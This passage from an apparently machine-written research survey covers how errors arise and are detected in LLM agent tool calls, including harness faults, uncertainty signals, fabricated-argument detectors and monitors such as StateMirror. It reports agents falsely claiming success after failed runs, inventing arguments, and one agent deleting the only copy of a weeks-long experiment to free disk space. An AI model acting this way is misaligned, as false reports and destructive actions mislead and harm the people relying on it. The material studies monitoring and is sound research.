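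The fault also persisted in later turns. The server rebuilt the conversation from its structured record before each turn, and the stray marker came back as ordinary characters. The team found the problem when cache lookups suddenly began failing partway through a run, because the rebuilt text no longer matched the server's stored copy.

The team fixed this by making the server return an explicit error for malformed output. The harness then requests a new output before the bad one can enter the conversation.

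It isn't clear how much of the fault was the model's. Gupta and colleagues write that random sampling at a high setting made the model put markers in the wrong places, but they also describe the server as inserting the marker. A corrected version of the server eliminated the parsing errors, which suggests the server was at least partly responsible. If the model wrote some of the stray markers, the retries also gave it a second chance after its own mistakes, so the gain of 22.6 percentage points overstates the harm done by the software.

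A case from Woo and colleagues shows that the model and the server can both contribute to a wrong call. Qwen3-32B had to copy a file path that contained Korean characters. At one of these characters, it gave the marker that opens a new message a probability of 28% and the correct character 7%. The team's server allowed the marker, which cut the call short. On llama.cpp, the model also gave the marker a higher probability, but a grammar kept the call valid, and the path was missing the character. When the team changed its server to forbid such markers inside a call, the model wrote the whole path correctly.

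### How Windows shells alter commands

A correctly parsed command can still change before it runs. In *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) use the term "intent-execution correspondence" to mean that the action that runs is the one the model's call describes. "Intent" here means the call as written, even if the model wrote the wrong path.

The team collected 47,828 shell calls that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and OpenAI's Codex had made for six developers at one company. To see what each stage received without running the commands again, the researchers replaced the receiving program with one that only reported its input. They found several kinds of change:

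- Git Bash, as Claude Code launched it, merged pairs of backslashes and cut off commands after about 8,000 characters.
- Windows PowerShell 5.1 lost quotation marks when it passed arguments to other programs, so `console.log("test")` could arrive as `console.log(test)`. It also dropped or split some arguments.
- The older shell cmd.exe stopped reading at the first line break.

In the replay, 1,199 calls changed, which is 2.5% of all calls and 10% of the 11,982 calls with features that put them at risk, such as backslash pairs or great length. The true number is higher because the replay used the shortest wrapper that the harness adds to a command, and longer wrappers cut off more text.

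Of the 426 calls that failed with a Bash or Python parsing error, the model wrote 84 incorrectly, and 36 failed in another program that the command started. The other 306 (72%) were correct when the model wrote them. But 253 of those commands were too long, so the 72% mostly reflects a single fault in how Claude Code launched Git Bash. Parsing errors are only one kind of failure, and the 306 calls make up 0.6% of all shell calls.

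Each of the 306 errors appeared to the agent as a mistake in its own text. The agent recovered from 162 by retrying, which took two to eight steps. It gave up on 30 after retrying and never retried after the other 114, though some of those may not have mattered to the task.

Before the team installed its repair, 663 calls ran with merged backslashes, and 535 of them (81%) returned no sign of a problem. Nobody measured how many of those 535 calls did harm.

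In a test with Git, thirteen models had to save a change with a message containing quotation marks, using a PowerShell launch that altered commands. All the models wrote a correct command, but only 1 of 39 runs saved the intended message. In 19 runs, the agent wrongly reported success.

### Linux, and the tools themselves

Most of these problems don't occur on Linux if the harness passes the command to the shell as a single argument. All 161,214 Codex calls in one sample were passed this way and arrived as written. The Terminus-2 harness instead types commands into a terminal, where a tab or an exclamation mark can trigger a shell feature. This altered commands in 137 of 4,356 scored leaderboard runs (3%).

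The mistake can also be in how a harness uses the shell. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in Google's Gemini CLI in which a model wrote a valid commit message containing backticks. The shell treated the text between them as a command and dropped it from the message.

Some tools alter the values they receive. Yang and colleagues tested 22 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools to agents, and found that 10 changed at least one call. One turned a backslash in a web address into a forward slash, another described a database table that didn't exist, and both reported success.

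The effect of a wrong argument also depends on the harness. Of the 255 bug reports that Chen and colleagues studied, 62 involved unexpected arguments. These usually crashed agents built with the framework LangChain, whereas Gemini CLI more often got stuck repeating the call. Users and developers also disagreed about what was to blame. Users blamed the harness or proposed changing it in 168 cases, while developers explicitly blamed the model in 39 and often took no clear position. Bug reports can't show how common these faults are, since people report only what they notice.

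### Effects on benchmark scores and rankings

Altered calls can change which model looks better. Yang and colleagues gave models 135 questions that each required a chain of three to seven tool calls. The table shows how many more questions Qwen2.5-72B answered than Hermes-3, a model based on Llama 3.1 70B.

| How the calls reached the tools | Qwen2.5-72B's lead |
|---|---|
| Directly, as JSON | 29 |
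| Through two kinds of PowerShell launch | −2 and −3 |
| Through the same launches after repair | 5 and 4 |

The ranking flipped, but altered calls explain only a small part of the change. Even after the repair, Qwen2.5-72B led by 4 or 5 questions rather than 29, so having to write shell commands instead of JSON apparently removed most of its lead. A lead of two or three questions out of 135 could also be chance.

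In another test, the software passed the task instructions to an agent called Qwen Code as a command-line argument on Windows. Most of the instructions lost everything after the first line, and every run scored zero. With the instructions in a file, the agent passed 6 of 30 runs, about the same as on Linux.

In tasks that the team had designed to trigger alterations, agents also reported 665 of 949 failed runs (70%) as completed. This rate doesn't apply to ordinary work, and most of the models were old.

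A model may also get the same score with a faulty launch as with a sound one, because its efforts to work around the software's faults can offset the damage they do. *QuoteBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates these two effects using 56 tasks that require careful quoting.

### Content-filter crashes in Who&When

Software faults also affect the evidence on who or what makes a run fail. In 26 of the 58 hand-crafted runs in the Who&When collection (45%), the model provider's content filter rejected a request from the orchestrator, the agent that directs the others, and the orchestrator crashed. In 25 of these runs, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Wang and colleagues found the crashes with a simple text search, so this result, unlike most of their study, doesn't depend on Claude's labels. The same search found none in the other 126 runs.

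The people who labelled the collection had to name a responsible agent for every failure. Of the 25 runs with a made-up answer, they blamed the orchestrator for 4 and another agent, most often the web surfer, for 21. Those agents may well have made the labelled mistakes. But the runs might have recovered if the filter hadn't stopped them, so we can't tell from the labels whether those mistakes caused the failures.

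A program trained on these labels to name the responsible agent will be scored as correct when it blames the web surfer for a crash. The crashes also affect how to read Wang and colleagues' own error shares, which describe where each run first went wrong and not always what ended it.

### The same error, delivered differently

The surrounding software also affects what an agent does after an error. Woo and colleagues gave models the error from a failed call and a sentence of advice, such as that the failure was temporary and a retry should work. In one version, both appeared in the tool's result. In the other, the software removed the failed call and put both in a note in the user's message. The table shows how often models did the right thing in the first version and then in the second.

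| Model | Retried after a temporary error | Stopped after a permanent error |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 55% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98% → 100% | 10% → 0% |

The note made the Qwen models much better at retrying, but Llama-3.1-8B kept calling the tool when it should have stopped. The larger Llama-3.3-70B stopped in 95% of cases when the software left the error unchanged and in 2% when the software replaced the failed call with the note. The larger model stopped every time when the software kept the failed call and added the note as a new user message.

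The team then built this last version into its server, which had to recognise errors by itself. On ToolMaze, a benchmark with planted tool failures, success after visible errors rose by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for larger ones. The change made no measurable difference on another benchmark.

The second benchmark, from *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026), tested whether agents notice faults at all. Agents treated the failure as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error, but in only 58.8% of trials where the tool returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials with no fault, so they noticed fewer of the wrong values than the 58.8% suggests.

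Recovery rates, including the one in Shan and colleagues' data, therefore depend partly on how the harness presents errors.

### Comparing what the model wrote with what the tool received

Before blaming an error on the model's reasoning or its arguments, researchers should compare the tokens that the model produced with what the tool received. Let $a$ be the action that the model's output describes and $r_i$ the action that stage $i$ receives. The fault enters at the first stage where the two differ:

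$$\min \{\, i : r_i \neq a \,\}$$

If the software always runs the call exactly as the model wrote it, the remaining question is whether a mistake began in the reasoning text or in the argument.

Calls have to be compared by meaning, because two different strings can describe the same action. Yang and colleagues do this with the receiving program's own parser. When they compared the strings directly, they wrongly flagged 15 of 35 unchanged calls.

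The method was tested on 102 failures with human labels, 56 of which the software had caused. It correctly attributed 54 of the 56 to the software and wrongly attributed one other failure to it. A language model judge that read only the log attributed 97 of the 102 to the agent's model. The judge was Qwen2.5-72B, which is now old, but a better judge would have the same difficulty because the log doesn't contain what each stage received.

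The researchers also replayed failed benchmark runs with the same actions, repairing only the stage that had changed a call. Of 173 runs with a changed call, 137 (79%) then succeeded, compared with none of the 187 failed runs without one. This is stronger evidence of what caused the failures than the TrajErrBench labels. Repairing one stage may not be enough, though. With a launch that altered calls at two stages, 38 of the 69 failures caused by the software became visible only after the team had repaired the first stage.

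Yang and colleagues start from the call that the harness recorded, so they can't catch a parsing fault like the one in gpt-oss-120b's tool names. Finding such faults requires the model's raw tokens, which people who run an open-weight model can save. But users of a commercial service usually receive only the parsed call.

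## Does a model's uncertainty show where the error is?

A model's uncertainty gives some warning that a tool call will fail, but it is a poor guide to where the error began. In one study, coding agents tended to be unusually uncertain in their reasoning before a failing call, but unusually confident in the call itself. Models also tend to be confident when they invent an argument, so the usual measures of uncertainty miss many fabricated values.

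### Entropy and surprisal

If a model gives a token $y$ the probability $p(y)$, the token's surprisal is

$$s = -\ln p(y)$$

so an unlikely token has a high surprisal. Token entropy is the average surprisal over all the candidates for the next token, weighted by their probabilities:

$$H = -\sum_v p(v) \ln p(v)$$

Suppose the online shop's agent has written `src` and can continue with only two tokens.

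| Probabilities | Entropy | Surprisal if it writes `/payment` |
|---|---|---|
| `/payments` 0.50, `/payment` 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| `/payments` 0.01, `/payment` 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.01 |

In both lines the agent may end up editing the old copy, but only the first gives any warning. The second is what one would expect from an agent that falsely believes the old folder contains the payment code. Low entropy means that the model has settled on a token, whether or not the token is right. (The source margin in the copying experiments is a related measure, which compares the correct token with its strongest rival.)

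### Uncertain reasoning, confident calls

People who use commercial models often can't see these probabilities. Grotov and Malykh therefore used a small open model, Qwen3-4B, to compute how likely it would have been to write each token of an agent's text. They call the method Speculative Uncertainty, after speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes tokens for a larger one to accept or reject. They measure Qwen3-4B's entropy, which represents the agent's uncertainty only as far as the two models make similar predictions. To make those predictions more similar, they trained Qwen3-4B on 10,000 runs by the agent, Qwen3-Coder-480B.

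They then plotted entropy along the steps of 500 runs. It was high in the reasoning text and dropped sharply where the tool call began. This makes sense because reasoning can continue in many ways, whereas a call has a fixed syntax and often repeats names that the agent has just written.

Compared with successful calls, failing calls had higher entropy in the reasoning text before the call but lower entropy in the call itself.

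The reason for the low entropy isn't clear. An agent that doesn't know what to do may fall back on a familiar command, which is easy to predict. Or failing calls may tend to be of different types than successful ones. Running a new script is more likely to produce an error than opening a file, and the two may also differ in how predictable their text is. The plot doesn't separate calls by type, so it can't rule out this second explanation.

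In *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also linked errors to uncertain reasoning, using competition mathematics problems solved without tools. Gemini 3 Pro marked where each solution first went wrong, and people checked its labels. On average, entropy spiked at those points and stayed higher in the faulty passages that followed. More than 85% of the errors began in the first 30% of the text. When the researchers restarted failed solutions just before the error, more than 20% reached the right answer in at least one new attempt, so the model could have avoided many of these mistakes.

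That study used a model with only 1.5 billion parameters. It also shows an average difference in uncertainty between sound and faulty passages, but it doesn't show that a spike reliably identifies an error. A model may well be uncertain where several continuations would all work.

### What separating the two parts gains

If failure raises entropy in the reasoning and lowers it in the call, an average over the whole step can hide both changes. Here is an example with made-up values:

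| | Reasoning text | Tool call | Average, if equally long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call succeeds | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.55 |
| Call fails | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.55 |

With $n_r$ tokens of reasoning and $n_a$ tokens in the call, the average is

$$\bar H = \frac{n_r H_r + n_a H_a}{n_r + n_a}$$

When the two parts are equally long, the changes cancel exactly. With 300 tokens of reasoning and 100 in the call, the averages are 0.675 and 0.775, which differ by half as much as the reasoning entropies do. The average also changes with the length of each part, even if the entropy in both stays the same. A classifier that receives the two values separately can treat high entropy as a bad sign in the reasoning and a good sign in the call.

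Grotov and Malykh's classifier is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability. It uses the last three steps. For each part, it receives the length and statistics such as the mean, maximum and trend of three measures: the entropy, the surprisal, and the gap between the draft's most likely token and the one the agent wrote.

The researchers compared this with several alternatives, including Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC), from Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*. HTC computes 48 statistics from the agent's own token probabilities but doesn't separate reasoning from calls. These are the results on SWE-bench Verified:

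| Method | Needs the agent's own probabilities | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the agent states | No | 0.57 |
| Untrained draft, separate parts | No | 0.61 |
| Average token probability | Yes | 0.65 |
| Trained draft, parts pooled | No | 0.71 |
| Trained draft, separate parts | No | 0.76 or 0.77 |
| HTC | Yes | 0.82 |

An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Separating the parts raised AUROC from 0.71 to 0.76 when the draft had the same training. The 0.77 comes from a draft trained on the agent's full probabilities instead of only its text. Each figure is from a single run, so the 0.05 gain could be partly due to chance, but it was the same size on the two other test sets.

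HTC did best even though it pools the two parts, which suggests that access to the agent's own probabilities mattered more than separating the parts. Pooling must also preserve some of the signal, at least when a method uses more than a simple average. A version of HTC that keeps the parts separate would test the idea more directly, but the comparison doesn't include one.

Training the draft made the largest difference, especially when the training data came from the same agent. On runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an untrained draft scored 0.60, one trained on Qwen's runs scored 0.69, and one trained on Claude's own runs scored 0.76. The method may therefore partly detect calls that are unusual for a particular agent, which is useful for prediction but isn't quite the same as measuring the agent's own uncertainty.

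The study also defines failure narrowly. A call succeeds if it finishes with exit code 0, which signals that the program ran without an error. About 85% of the calls in the training runs succeeded. The edit to the shop's old payment file would count as a success, while a test that correctly exposes a bug would usually count as a failure, because test programs report failed tests with a nonzero code. So the method predicts which calls will report an error, and agents often recover from those errors. The results don't show whether uncertainty also reveals the errors that make a task fail.

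### Confident fabrication

Token entropy does much worse at detecting invented arguments. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2026), in *Actionable Hallucination Detection*, tested this with a simulated user who leaves out details, for example by asking for a flight to Sydney without giving a departure city or a date. If the agent books a flight with a date that the user neither stated nor implied, the date counts as "ungrounded", however plausible it is.

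The table shows how well each method detected ungrounded arguments written by Qwen3-4B. The first column covers tasks from the collection used in training, but with different tools. The second covers ToolAlpaca, a separate collection based on real-world services.

| Method | AUROC, same collection | AUROC, new collection |
|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 0.674 | 0.485 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.639 | 0.460 |
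| Probe of the agent's internal states | 0.782 | 0.616 |
| Separate model that reads the text | 0.915 | 0.884 |
| Latent Critic | 0.966 | 0.925 |

On the new collection, token entropy located errors no better than guessing. The agent often gave an invented value a probability above 80%, and it was sometimes uncertain about values the user had provided. Semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ, had a similar problem because the samples tended to agree.

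Vijayvargiya and Lokesh's own detector, the Latent Critic, is a small set of extra weights that processes the same tokens as the agent and, after a call, writes a verdict such as "ungrounded: date". It named the right argument more than 80% of the time. At a threshold that falsely flagged 1% of grounded calls, it caught 38.7% of ungrounded ones, compared with 28.3% for the separate model and 3.8% for the probe.

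The separate model shows that a monitor can reach 0.915 without any measure of uncertainty. It had only 4 billion parameters and was trained on the same examples as the Latent Critic, but its only input was the text. The text was presumably enough because anyone can check whether the user gave a date by reading the conversation.

The Latent Critic's advantage over the text reader was also smaller for a second agent, Llama-xLAM-2-8B. It scored 0.926 against 0.903 on the first collection and 0.649 against 0.630 on the new one, so neither method transferred well. The rows aren't perfectly comparable because the entropy methods and the probe only had to distinguish ungrounded calls from correct ones, while the other two methods also had to handle calls to the wrong tool.

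Partly invented values are harder to catch. If the user says "2 PM" and the tool requires a date and time, the agent may keep the correct time and make up the date. The Latent Critic sometimes missed these cases.

### When a detector can see a fabricated argument

Vijayvargiya and Lokesh also tested when the signal appears. In 500 cases, they ran the Latent Critic at several points while the agent was writing its call. The table shows the average probability it assigned to "ungrounded".

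| Point in the call | Probability of "ungrounded" |
|---|---|
| Before the call | 19.5% |
| After the tool's name | 16.3% |
| After the faulty argument's name, such as `date` | 95.2% |

Vijayvargiya and Lokesh conclude that the detection is "reactive, not prescient", because the signal emerges when the model writes the flawed argument. The experiment doesn't establish whether the error itself also begins in the tool call.

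The jump comes at the first point where the text reveals the error. Once the agent has written `date` in a conversation that contains no date, almost anything it writes next must be invented. Before that, it could still have asked the user or left the argument out. A low probability before the call may therefore be a reasonable forecast about something the agent hadn't yet done.

It also matters that the detector was trained to classify completed calls, not to predict them. It still performed well when a call stopped after the argument's name, so the missing text alone doesn't explain the low early figures. Recognising a fabricated argument is a different task from predicting that the agent will write one, and a detector trained to predict fabrication might find an earlier signal. Cheng and colleagues' probe, for example, predicted whether a model needed a tool from the model's activations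 just before it responded.

The agent may also have made its mistake before the call, when it decided to book a flight instead of asking for the date. Under a first-divergence rule, that decision is the origin of the error. The annotators of TrajErrBench could have classified it as a missing assumption check, which is a reasoning error. The Latent Critic's timing shows when it can detect the consequence of that decision.

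One could test this by stopping the agent just before the call and sampling many continuations from that point. If nearly all of them contained an invented date, the earlier text would have made the error almost certain, but if only a few did, the error would depend on the tokens sampled while writing the call.

### What internal states add

Probes that read a model's activations are an alternative to token probabilities. Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*, trained one on calls to calculators for tasks such as loans and body mass index. The probe reads the model's last layer at the start of the function's name, at the arguments and at the closing bracket. A call counted as faulty if its function or arguments differed from the reference answer.

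| Model | Share of calls that were sound | Probe's accuracy | Faulty calls caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 86% | 53% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 73% | 61% |
| Qwen-7B | 83% | 74% | 62% |

A program that approves every call would have the accuracy shown in the first column of figures. For Qwen-7B, that program would be more accurate than the probe, and about two thirds of the probe's alarms were false. For the other two models, the probe added information.

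Running the same request three times and comparing the calls worked better in most respects. This method had almost no false alarms, and it caught 79% of faulty calls for GPT-OSS-20B and 73% for Llama, but only 45% for Qwen. Healy and colleagues report higher recall for their probe, but the recall figures they use for it are averages over sound and faulty calls. The comparison is also rough because the two methods were apparently tested on different mixes of calls. Llama's reported accuracy of 93.5% with repeated calls would be impossible if 43% of the calls were faulty and the method missed 27% of them.

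Repetition worked here but semantic entropy failed on fabricated arguments, probably because the errors were of different kinds. A model that sets up a calculation incorrectly may get it right on another try, whereas a model that fills in a missing date may choose the same plausible value each time.

Healy and colleagues also tried ten ways of combining Qwen-7B's activations. AUROC barely changed, ranging from 0.716 to 0.721, and using the final token alone worked as well as averaging over the whole sequence. So the probe can indicate that a call contains an error, but these results don't suggest that it can locate the error within the call.

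In The Latent Critic, it is unclear whether the error signal comes from the agent or from the detector. A simple probe of the unmodified Qwen3-4B scored 0.782 on the first collection and 0.616 on the new one, and a more flexible probe scored 0.808 and 0.678. A simple probe trained on the activations produced with the Critic's extra weights scored 0.944 and 0.915. The researchers interpret this as the Critic amplifying a signal that the agent already had. But the extra weights also process the conversation and the call, so they may have learned to compare the two. The stronger signal would then come from the detector's own check, and the agent might never have represented the date as missing.

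In another experiment, the researchers took the Critic's internal state from an ungrounded call and inserted it while the Critic was judging a sound one. The verdict changed to "ungrounded" in 96% of cases, although the text was still sound. This shows that the verdict depends on that internal state, but it doesn't show whether the agent had the information before the Critic processed the call.

### Where the pattern breaks down

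Tool calls can have higher entropy than reasoning text. *Learning Where to Look* (2026) studies models that answer questions about an image by zooming in on parts of it. To zoom in, a model has to write the coordinates of a box. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the mean entropy was 0.522 for these coordinates, 0.229 for reasoning tokens and 0.006 for the final answer.

This is the opposite of the pattern in coding agents, probably because the tasks differ. Like the phone agents described earlier, the model has to work out the coordinates from the image instead of copying them from text. Errors in these coordinates also mattered, since the model had zoomed in on the wrong place in about 74% of its wrong answers. The sample is small, as the percentages are consistent with 17 of 23 wrong answers.

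A good box can still have high entropy. A box that starts a few pixels further left may show the same object, so the model can spread its probability over several good answers. The averages cover all the questions and don't separate good boxes from bad ones.

Uncertainty also depends on what has just happened in the run. *Agentic Reinforced Policy Optimization* (Dong, Mao and colleagues, 2025) found that entropy rose sharply in the first 10 to 50 tokens after a tool result. It rose more after search results than after Python output, perhaps because a page of text leaves more to interpret than a number. In most agents, those first tokens begin the next step's reasoning text, so part of the high entropy in reasoning may come from its position after new information. A monitor that flags every spike would often flag an agent that is only reading a result.

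In *AlphaDiana*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) seem to find the opposite, that entropy often falls after a tool result. But they plot entropy by position after the result, so both findings could hold if entropy jumps at first and then declines. More importantly for a monitor, entropy fell in runs that ended with wrong answers as well as in those that ended with right ones.

The same study found that changing only the harness can reverse the relation between entropy and failure. Zhou and colleagues asked Gemma-4-31B questions about images, either without tools or through one of three harnesses.

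| Setup | Entropy of wrong runs compared with correct ones |
|---|---|
| No tools | Many long wrong runs with low entropy |
| OpenCode | Many long wrong runs with low entropy |
| OpenClaw | Largely the same |
| ZeroClaw | Higher |

A rule that treats high entropy as a warning might help with ZeroClaw but miss many wrong runs in OpenCode. The pattern also changed with the number of tool calls. In OpenCode, entropy in wrong runs peaked at about four calls, but among runs with six or more calls, correct runs had higher entropy than wrong ones. These figures cover only the most likely candidates for each token, so they may understate the entropy where the model spread probability across many unlikely ones.

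### From single steps to whole runs

Token probabilities can also help predict whether an entire run will succeed. Zhang and colleagues designed HTC for this purpose and tested it on several sets of questions that agents answered using tools.

| Questions | Stated confidence | Average probability in last step | HTC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (facts) | 0.655 | 0.699 | 0.752 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.593 | 0.614 | 0.706 |
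| HLE (very hard expert questions) | 0.614 | 0.604 | 0.644 |

(All figures are AUROC, and the HTC column is for the version that selects a few of the 48 statistics.)

The most useful single statistic usually described the first or last step, but the errors were not necessarily there. An agent that makes a mistake in the middle of a run may be unsure of its final answer as a result. The useful statistics also varied by task. A version trained on SimpleQA did as well on another set of factual questions as a version trained on that set, but it scored only 0.629 on GPQA.

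A well-calibrated method can still be poor at telling successful runs from failed ones. On HLE, HTC reduced calibration error, the average gap between predicted and actual success rates, from 0.656 for stated confidence to 0.031, but its AUROC of 0.644 was only modestly better than chance. If agents fail most questions in a set, a program can be well calibrated by predicting a low chance of success every time. In Grotov and Malykh's tests, a program that always predicted the average success rate had a calibration error of 0.008, lower than the 0.024 of their trained method, although it couldn't tell one call from another.

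Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that accurate probabilities for each step don't guarantee an accurate probability for the whole run. Suppose an agent takes ten steps and each is correct 95% of the time. If the mistakes are independent, $0.95^{10} \approx 60\%$ of runs have no mistakes. If all the mistakes occur in the same runs, up to 95% have none. The 95% figure for each step is accurate in both cases.

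Lin and colleagues found that errors in real runs were linked. They tested four models on runs of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence didn't consistently predict success better than the step number alone. Combining results from all stages of a run also hid overconfidence that appeared only in later steps.

*TRACER* (2026) combines uncertainty with signs of trouble in the agent's behaviour, because token-level confidence can stay high while an agent repeats itself or misuses tools. Its risk score for a step is the largest of four weighted measures: surprisal, repetition, a mismatch between the action and its result, and poor coordination with the user. An agent that confidently repeats itself can therefore still get a high score. In the airline run described earlier, the repeated payment attempts might have produced a high score, but only after the agent had made its mistaken offer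 to the customer.

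## Where should a monitor look?

A monitor is anything that reads a trajectory and flags probable errors, before or after a call runs. It should check the arguments of every tool call, because software can do this in milliseconds. It should save slower checks of the reasoning for the few points where an agent commits to a plan or to something it can't undo. Argument checks catch many errors, but probably few of the decisive ones. Reasoning checks target the decisive errors, but the best language models find the first mistake in fewer than a third of long runs. Warnings can also do harm, since agents in two studies often solved fewer tasks when a monitor predicted a failure and interrupted them.

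### Matching each error to its evidence

A monitor can recognise a wrong value only by comparing it with something, and the right comparison depends on the error.

| Error | What to compare it with | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Path, module or option that doesn't exist | The current workspace and the tool's schema | Passes a wrong path that exists |
| Fabricated value | The conversation and earlier tool results | Users often imply a value without writing it out |
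| Copying error | The source string | The monitor has to know which string the agent meant |
| False belief | Earlier tool results, or a new look at the environment | Slow, and needs judgment |
| Wrong plan | The user's request and the rules of the task | Needs judgment, and requests can be vague |
| Command altered by the harness | What the tool received | Ordinary logs don't contain it |

The simplest check for a fabricated value is to search the conversation for it. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh tried this and got an AUROC of only 0.67. About a quarter of the legitimate values did not appear word for word, for example because the user said "tomorrow" and the tool needed a date. And 51% of the fabricated values did appear somewhere in the conversation, often in connection with something else.

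The search should work better for identifiers, which people rarely paraphrase. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulated a customer-support desk and planted one fault at a time in correct runs. A program with eight fixed rules checked, among other things, whether each value had appeared in the request or in an earlier result. It caught all 50 calls that used an invented product code and raised no false alarms in 100 clean runs. Those runs came from a script that always copies exactly, so real agents would probably cause some false alarms.

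A similar search can catch copying errors. If an ID in a call appears nowhere in the context, but the context contains an ID that differs by one character, the agent has probably miscopied that ID. This doesn't work for the online shop, because both `src/payment` and `src/payments` are in the context. There the monitor has to compare the call with the sentence just before it, which would reveal the slip in the path but not the false belief.

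False beliefs and wrong plans need broader checks. Claude judged which kinds of check could have caught the error in each of the 95 failed multi-agent runs that Wang and colleagues studied.

| Check | Runs in which it could have caught the error |
|---|---|
| A separate judge that reads the evidence the agents ignored | 74% |
| A fixed statement of the goal, limits and acceptance criteria | 67% |
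| Testing beliefs against the environment before acting | 43% |
| A rule for stopping runs that are stuck | 40% |
| A record of where each stored fact came from | 38% |

The judge comes first because most of these runs contained evidence against the error, but no agent had used it. The percentages are probably too high, because nobody reran the agents with the checks in place. Going back to a saved state would have helped less often, because in 56 of the runs the fault was in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, and the agent would have repeated it.

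### How StateMirror checks a call

StateMirror, the detector built by Shan and colleagues, compares coding agents' calls with the workspace before they run. It uses fixed rules and no language model, and works in four stages:

1. It converts the call to a standard form that includes the working folder, the tool's arguments and any shell command. If the command runs a Python script, StateMirror reads the script too.
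2. It extracts the conditions that the call takes for granted. For example, the line `from dvc import DVC` requires a package called `dvc` that contains the name `DVC`. Reading a file requires the file to exist, but creating one usually requires only the folder.
3. It looks up each condition in the live workspace without running the call or changing anything. In the example, the package exists but contains no `DVC`, so the second condition is false.
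4. It reports each false condition to the agent. If it can't tell whether a condition holds, it lets the call pass.

In the notation of the earlier formula for faulty calls, the second stage finds $\phi(a)$ and the third computes $\psi(p, s)$ for each condition $p$.

StateMirror can either log its warnings or block the call. It blocks a call only if the call can't work without the missing item. It lets a test run even if a package the test needs is missing, because the agent may want to see the resulting error.

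Shan and colleagues tested it on 2,508 calls from failed runs by four coding agents. People had confirmed that 1,401 of these calls relied on something false. In the table, precision is the share of flagged calls that were faulty, recall is the share of faulty calls that the method flagged, and F1 combines the two.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| StateMirror | 0.940 | 0.722 | 0.817 |
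| Extracting conditions but assuming all are false | 0.579 | 0.979 | 0.728 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus as judge | 0.694 | 0.535 | 0.604 |
| Codex 5.6 Sol as judge | 0.640 | 0.542 | 0.587 |
| Kimi K3 as judge | 0.771 | 0.445 | 0.565 |

F1 is a poor guide here because 56% of the calls were faulty. A program that flagged every call would score 0.72, more than any of the three language models scored. Precision is more informative, and StateMirror's is much higher than theirs. The language models were also at a disadvantage because they received a summary of the repository and couldn't look things up in the repository itself. The comparison therefore supports checking the workspace more strongly than it supports avoiding language models.

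StateMirror took a median of 1.5 milliseconds per call, compared with 17.73 seconds for Qwen3.7 Plus. The delay matters because this kind of monitor has to check every call. Runs in a separate test averaged 56 steps and 739 seconds, so a judge that took 17.73 seconds per step would add about 990 seconds, more than doubling the length of the run.

In the live test of 3,829 calls, StateMirror gave 50 warnings, and 46 of those calls failed when they ran. Its false alarm rate was higher in the benchmark, where it flagged 64 of the 1,107 calls it should have passed, or 5.8%. At that rate, it would have raised about 220 false alarms in the live test, and its precision would have been lower than in the benchmark because far fewer calls are faulty in live use. The benchmark was probably harder because its calls came from a search for failures, whereas most calls in a live run are routine.

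Agents also repaired 95 of 100 sampled calls when given a warning but no error message from the environment. In the replay of 79 runs described earlier, blocking the faulty calls reduced token use by 11.8% without changing the number of tasks solved.

StateMirror missed 390 faulty calls. In 288 of them, the second stage failed to identify the assumption behind the call, for instance because it was in a command-line option or an argument to a library function. StateMirror also can't check for things that come into existence only while a program runs.

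Better extraction would not help with a value that exists but is wrong, such as the path of the shop's old payment file. It also would not stop some much more harmful calls. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that ran out of disk space and cleared the largest folder it could find. The folder held the only copy of an experiment that had been running for weeks. The folder's path was valid, and the benchmark scored the run as solved.

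### Blocking calls that look uncertain

A monitor can also block a call when the agent seems likely to fail, without identifying a specific fault. Grotov and Malykh did this with their failure score, calculated from a small draft model's predictions. If the estimated chance of success is below a threshold, their gate blocks the call, adds a hint that it would probably fail, and has the agent try again. Scoring a step takes about 100 milliseconds on one A100 graphics processor. They tested the gate on SWE-bench Verified and on DA-Code, a set of data-analysis tasks.

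| | SWE-bench Verified | DA-Code |
|---|---|---|
| Calls that failed, without → with the gate | 21% → 15% | 14% → 6% |
| Change in tokens per task | −14% | −19% |
| Tasks solved, without → with the gate | 49% → 44% | 64% → 63% |

The gate reduced errors and costs, but the agent's solve rate on SWE-bench Verified fell by five points. Each figure comes from a single run, so part of the drop could be chance. The base rates may also help explain it.

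Let $\pi$ be the share of calls that are faulty, $R$ the share of faulty calls that the gate blocks, and $F$ the share of sound calls that it blocks. The share of blocked calls that are really faulty is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1 - \pi) F}$$

On SWE-bench Verified, $\pi = 0.21$, $R = 0.72$ and $F = 0.14$. On DA-Code, they are 0.14, 0.69 and 0.16.

| Per 1,000 calls | SWE-bench Verified | DA-Code |
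|---|---|---|
| Faulty calls | 210 | 140 |
| Faulty calls blocked | 151 | 97 |
| Sound calls blocked | 111 | 138 |
| Total blocked (before rounding) | 262 | 234 |
| Share of blocked calls that were faulty | 58% | 41% |

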